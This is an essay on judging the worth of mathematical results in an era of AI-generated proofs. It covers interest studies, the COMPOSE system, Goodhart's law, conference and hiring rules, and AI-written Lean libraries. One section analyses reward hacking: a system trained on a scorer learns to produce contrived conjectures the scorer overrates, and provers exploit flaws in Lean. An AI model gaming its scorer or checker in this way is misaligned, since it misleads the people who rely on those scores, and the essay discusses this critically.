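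In *A Matter of Interest*, participants rate how interesting a problem is and explain why, and the researchers compare their answers with those of language models. They also make an initial attempt to have models write problems that people find interesting. The explanations matter because two judges can give a problem the same rating for different reasons. If one likes its short statement and the other its unexpected answer, they will disagree about a problem with only one of these features. But these ratings measure whether a problem appeals to people when they first see it, not whether solving it would lead to further results.

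*What makes a theorem interesting?* describes COMPOSE, a 2026 system that comes closer to measuring that. Its designers, Busbib and Werman, give a language model a map of the citations between papers and a map of the dependencies between theorems in Mathlib. The model then writes theorems that future papers might state, and the designers score it by how well its theorems match later papers. This requires no panel of judges, but it rewards the model for predicting what mathematicians will publish, including routine extensions of recent papers. The test would also become weaker if AI systems wrote most of the later papers, because a model could then score well by writing the kinds of theorems that other models tend to write.

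### Gaming a measure of interest

A developer with a good scoring program would want to train AI systems to score well on it. In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), Benjamin Collas of Kyoto University argues against relying on this, citing Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. He adds that mathematicians value an idea because they can build on it, and that when an idea is ranked, nobody knows yet whether they can.

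The second point proves less than Collas suggests. Nobody knows tomorrow's weather either, but forecasters predict it fairly well by studying past days and what followed them. A scoring program could learn in the same way from old theorems whose later history is known. It would be least reliable for ideas with no close precedent, which include some of the most important ones.

Goodhart's law is the more serious problem, although mild selection does limited damage. Suppose a program's score for a conjecture is the conjecture's true worth plus an error, and that the two are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. If a developer picks the highest scorer from a large batch, half of its lead over the mean score will be error, on average, but its true worth will still be well above the mean.

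Training a system on a scorer's ratings is more dangerous than using them to pick from a batch, because training changes which conjectures the system writes. If it earns more reward for conjectures the scorer overrates, it will learn to write more of them, and the scorer's errors will grow while the conjectures get no better. For example, if the scorer gives high scores to theorems that link two subjects, the system can produce contrived links. Collas quotes research which found that language models' ideas already lean towards "bridge-like opportunities" more than human papers do. When a prover exploits a flaw in Lean, somebody can repair the kernel and run the proof again, but people who suspect a scorer of overrating a conjecture have no repaired scorer to run, so they have to judge the conjecture themselves.

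Some recent research agents use a second AI system to critique the research value of their conjectures. This check is weak if the critic shares the tastes of the system that wrote the conjectures, just as two AI judges of a translation can make the same mistakes.

### How benchmark makers choose problems

Most people who choose benchmark problems are looking for a good test of ability, so their choices don't rank results by how much they are worth proving. Problems proposed for Lean's formalization leaderboard should be hard and preferably have a published solution. The organiser typically drops a problem if a single query to Harmonic's Aristotle could solve it. People review each proposal before it is added, but a high score shows skill at formalizing difficult mathematics, whether or not anybody needed the results.

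Other benchmark makers do consider how interesting a problem is. The FrontierMath team chose its 68 open Erdős problems partly for their interest, and First Proof took its problems from mathematicians' own research, so at least one person had wanted each answer. Both relied on mathematicians to judge which problems to include, and neither measured how much more one problem matters than another.

Collas also warns against reading too much into the price of a solved problem. Each of OpenAI's ten August results cost about $2,000 in tokens. In his view, that money bought evidence that the model was good at the kind of task the company had selected. The price is not an estimate of what the theorems are worth, and it leaves out the cost of developing the model and of any failed attempts.

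### The supply of good problems

Good problems are scarcer than true statements, so a poor choice of what to prove wastes more than computing time. In September 2026 Tao warned that AI is using up good problems faster than mathematicians can replace them. He compared mathematics to a country surrounded by ocean but running short of drinking water.

A promising problem is usually a little too hard for existing methods, so solving it requires a new idea. To find such problems, mathematicians need to know roughly where existing methods stop working. Tao (2026) argues that AI has made this much harder to see. In many areas it solves easy and difficult problems alike, and although some problems remain too hard for it, no clear boundary separates them from the ones it can solve. The models keep changing, and AI companies don't disclose their models' failures. Knowing which of the roughly 4,000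 problems behind OpenAI's October release its model failed to solve would help mathematicians find that boundary.

Tao also worries about secrecy. He says that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can set off a massive AI effort to solve it before the original project has time to develop. Mathematicians may respond by keeping promising ideas to themselves, which would end a centuries-old tradition of openness. A faster or more trustworthy proof checker would not prevent this, and might make it more attractive to race to solve problems that other people are already working on.

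Frank Calegari is more optimistic. He describes the central problems of a field as "the most natural boundaries of our understanding", so in his view solving them opens up new places to explore. The Langlands program is a vast web of conjectures about numbers and symmetry, and he thinks solving every problem in it would no more finish number theory than the periodic table finished chemistry. OpenAI's release barely affected the program's general problems anyway.

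Other fields lost more. Calegari quotes Hugo Duminil-Copin, who works on percolation theory, the study of how fluids spread through random networks. Duminil-Copin wrote that the October release included claimed proofs of every major open problem he had ever publicly mentioned, including those in his grant proposals.

Calegari's historical example partly supports both sides. In 1972 Daniel Gorenstein announced a programme to classify the finite simple groups, and in 1983 he declared it complete, though others took two more decades to finish one case. Many deep questions remained, such as why the largest sporadic group, the Monster, exists at all, but with the famous problem gone, most mathematicians turned to other subjects. Calegari concludes that mathematicians should refuse to call a subject finished and that departments should hire people who go back to explore it. Solving a problem can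 therefore leave good new questions that few people want to work on. Tao agrees in *Math 2.0* that mathematics will always have further frontiers, but he fears that people may not find questions worth their time quickly enough.

### Generation, verification and digestion

Tao divides solving a problem into generating a proof, verifying it and digesting it, which means turning a correct proof into something people understand and can use. When proofs were scarce, mathematicians usually did much of the digesting while finding them. Tao says mathematics has moved to an "era of proof abundance" in which the three activities no longer keep pace with one another. After OpenAI released GPT-5.5, for example, nearly 20 claimed solutions were awaiting assessment on the Erdős problems website, up from one or two at a time.

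Lean can verify much of the backlog of solutions, but mathematicians then have to digest them. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero* reports that Tao compares AI to cars, which were faster than anything before them but clogged streets built for walking and horses. A person who works slowly towards a proof gains expertise, explores the surrounding mathematics and records instructive dead ends, while an AI system can go straight from the hypothesis to the result without doing any of this.

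The loss also affects the supply of problems. Tao (2026) lists "new targets located", along with insights and collaborations, among what mathematics loses when an AI system simply solves the problem. If mathematicians find many of their next questions by working through the last answer, a faster supply of answers that nobody has worked through will use up good problems without replacing them.

Tao (2026) has proposed that AI companies compete to be the first to announce a new mathematical insight instead of a solution. Picking a winner would be difficult because, although Comparator can settle a dispute over who has proved a given theorem, only people can judge whether something is an insight and whether it is new. Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, proposes in *If math is more than proof* (2026) that universities reward original "motivated explanations" much as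 they have rewarded proofs of open problems. People would have to judge these too, and good explanations might attract as many AI-written imitations as good theorems do.

Volunteers have started to work through the October release without waiting for such rewards. In *oai-math-revised*, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) invited anyone from students to professors to improve OpenAI's papers, which they found hard to understand and short of citations. They also asked for reviewers in each field. Calegari calls the original papers "atrociously written" but says they contain some tremendous ideas. Collas estimates that responsibility for correctness is now the easier half of the work, because machines can take it on, while reading a result, placing it in context, repairing it and teaching it can take people years.

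AI systems can help with this work, as they did with Michael Rubinstein's guide to the Riemann proof, but somebody still has to choose which of several hundred papers deserves a good guide first.

### Rationing attention

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has had to decide how to allocate its reviewers' time. Its 2025 and 2026 editions each received about 800 submissions. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone studies them. Submissions to similar conferences were already rising, by 50% in a year at one and 66% at another, while a large machine-learning conference went from 20,000 to 60,000.

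After what its organisers call intense debates, STOC adopted several experimental rules for 2027:

- No author may appear on more than five submissions.
- Submissions carry their authors' names and are public.
- An author must record a talk of 20 to 30 minutes explaining the work.
- Authors and reviewers may use language models, but must disclose it.

STOC's *Call for Papers* adds that every listed author must be human and take responsibility for the paper.

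The limit makes authors do some of the ranking, although none of these rules measures a paper's worth. Someone with 20 AI-assisted papers has to pick the best five, and the other 15 never reach a reviewer. The talk makes submission harder for people who can't explain their own result. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the talk should also explain why the results are interesting, so authors have to argue for their work's worth as well as its correctness.

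The rules did not keep submissions near their old level. The committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 papers, or perhaps many more without new rules, and STOC's public list has 1,665, slightly more than double the earlier figure. If each paper needs three reviews, the 99 committee members would each have to write about 50 or find other people to write them. With 800 papers, they would have had about 24 each. There might have been even more submissions without the rules, so we can't judge from the count alone whether they worked. A limit per author also doesn't stop submissions from growing when the number of authors increases.

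Reviewers don't have to watch the talks, which would total about 700 hours if every paper had a 25-minute talk. But they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. This saves time and makes sense for a conference whose main purposes include bringing people together to hear talks, but it also lets a reviewer turn down a correct and important theorem because its author explained it badly. Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026) raises the concern that the talks will count against non-native English speakers. The post adds that the five-paper limit may hurt students whose advisers write many papers, and that some authors may hold work back because they now have to publish it before the conference accepts it.

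Hiring committees have a similar problem. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, quotes a statement by a group of theory faculty on hiring in the age of AI. They recommend that committees consider at most three works produced since July 2026, chosen by the candidate, along with any number of earlier ones. They also recommend testing more thoroughly than before whether candidates understand this work, for example by asking them to explain it at a blackboard.

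Lance Fortnow, a theoretical computer scientist and former department chair, supports the guidelines and asks why it took AI to make the field put quality before quantity. Counting papers was already common, and he quotes the saying "Deans can't read but they can count." He doubts that the other sources of information will stay reliable. He expects candidates to word their statements about how they used AI carefully, or even misleadingly, once committees judge them by those statements. Recommendation letters have always been generous, and AI now seems to write many of them. He suggests that AI could read applications more thoroughly than committees do, and could even interview candidates about their research, but he suspects that departments would be uneasy about using it this way.

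Reading three works instead of 30 leaves time to judge each one properly and removes the reward for producing the other 27. But a committee that tests understanding is judging the candidate rather than the theorems. A person can understand an unimportant theorem perfectly, and Levent Alpöge had not mastered much of the Riemann proof when he released it. The guidelines may help departments hire good mathematicians, but they don't provide a way to rank theorems.

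### Mathlib and Tau Ceti

Lean's libraries also depend on human reviewers, whose time is scarce. Mathlib's 60 or so reviewers want definitions and theorems that are general and fit together, as well as proofs that compile. The library has grown by an average of about 280,000 lines a year. At that rate, adding the 13 million lines of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would take more than 46 years. A tidy version would be much shorter, but somebody would have to write it, and other contributions would have to wait while the reviewers checked it.

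In Tau Ceti, a library written by AI agents, people write and review the roadmaps, which set out the mathematics the library should contain. The agents write the code and review one another's contributions, following instructions written by people. They are instructed to look for mistranslated statements and vacuously true theorems, and to consider generality, naming and whether others could reuse the work. People can report problems, but the agents fix them.

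The founders avoid judging the worth of most new results by concentrating on foundational mathematics, which they describe as roughly what graduate students at a specialist conference would know. Generations of mathematicians have already decided that this material is worth learning. If somebody registers a credible plan to formalize recent research, Tau Ceti will leave those results out of its roadmaps. It will also delete material to make room for some student projects, which suggests that the founders aren't just trying to maximize the number of theorems.

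Tau Ceti's founders don't expect it to replace Mathlib. They call curation, clarity and understanding "explicitly human activities", and leave Mathlib's contributors to decide which parts of Tau Ceti to adopt and rework. So the agents can produce a large stock of reusable mathematics while people concentrate on what to request and polish. People still choose the contents of both libraries, but Tau Ceti requires far less human judgement per line of code.

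### Whether worth needs a panel

People who expect machines to also judge which theorems matter can point out that mathematics has never had a panel to decide this. Good ideas spread because people find them useful, and bad ones are forgotten. Referees and hiring committees make early guesses, but later mathematicians can overrule them by what they use.

With AI, people could see much sooner whether later work uses a result. Axiom extended the method of the Riemann proof within nine days. If AI systems do a growing share of research, they could try out thousands of new lemmas and learn within weeks which ones help them prove something else. People could then assign values to a few goals instead of rating each lemma, and a formula like the one for W would pass credit back to whatever helped reach those goals. Brando Miranda makes a similar argument about proofs, in which a person reads one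 short statement and leaves the long proof to the machine.

This seems a realistic way to reduce the work of judging, and it could cover most of the intermediate results in a large project. It works less well when the goals themselves are in question. A result gets credit only for helping to reach a goal that somebody has already chosen, so an idea that leads towards an unforeseen subject would get none at first. A lemma that helps an AI prover may also be useless to people, who can't quickly try thousands of combinations.

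AI systems might also learn to choose the goals. Amit Sahai, a computer scientist at UCLA, says the systems he has worked with are "already producing beautiful new ideas" and do far more than carry out arguments a strong researcher would already understand. In *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians* (2026), he expects future systems to have ideas people can't yet imagine. This is one expert's impression, but it conflicts with any claim that AI can only answer other people's questions. In August, Collas wrote that no system yet chose which definitions were worth making, but that he knew of nothing that would prevent this and would not bet against it.

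The UK's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences says human expertise will remain essential for identifying promising questions as AI takes on more of the technical work, in a report that Tao (2026) quotes in *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*. Mathematicians have an interest in that being true, and confident predictions about what AI can't do in mathematics have often been wrong. But AI systems learned to prove theorems with the help of a kernel that checked every attempt, and no comparable program can immediately determine whether a question was worth asking.

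Collas thinks that even if machines come to choose the concepts, a human will still have to recognise a good choice, because he defines the purpose of mathematics as human understanding. Someone who wants theorems only for engineering could instead judge an AI system's choices by whether the resulting devices work. For mathematics that people pursue for understanding, a fair test would be to let AI systems and mathematicians each pick a set of problems, solve both sets with the same tools, and see years later which answers people were still using.
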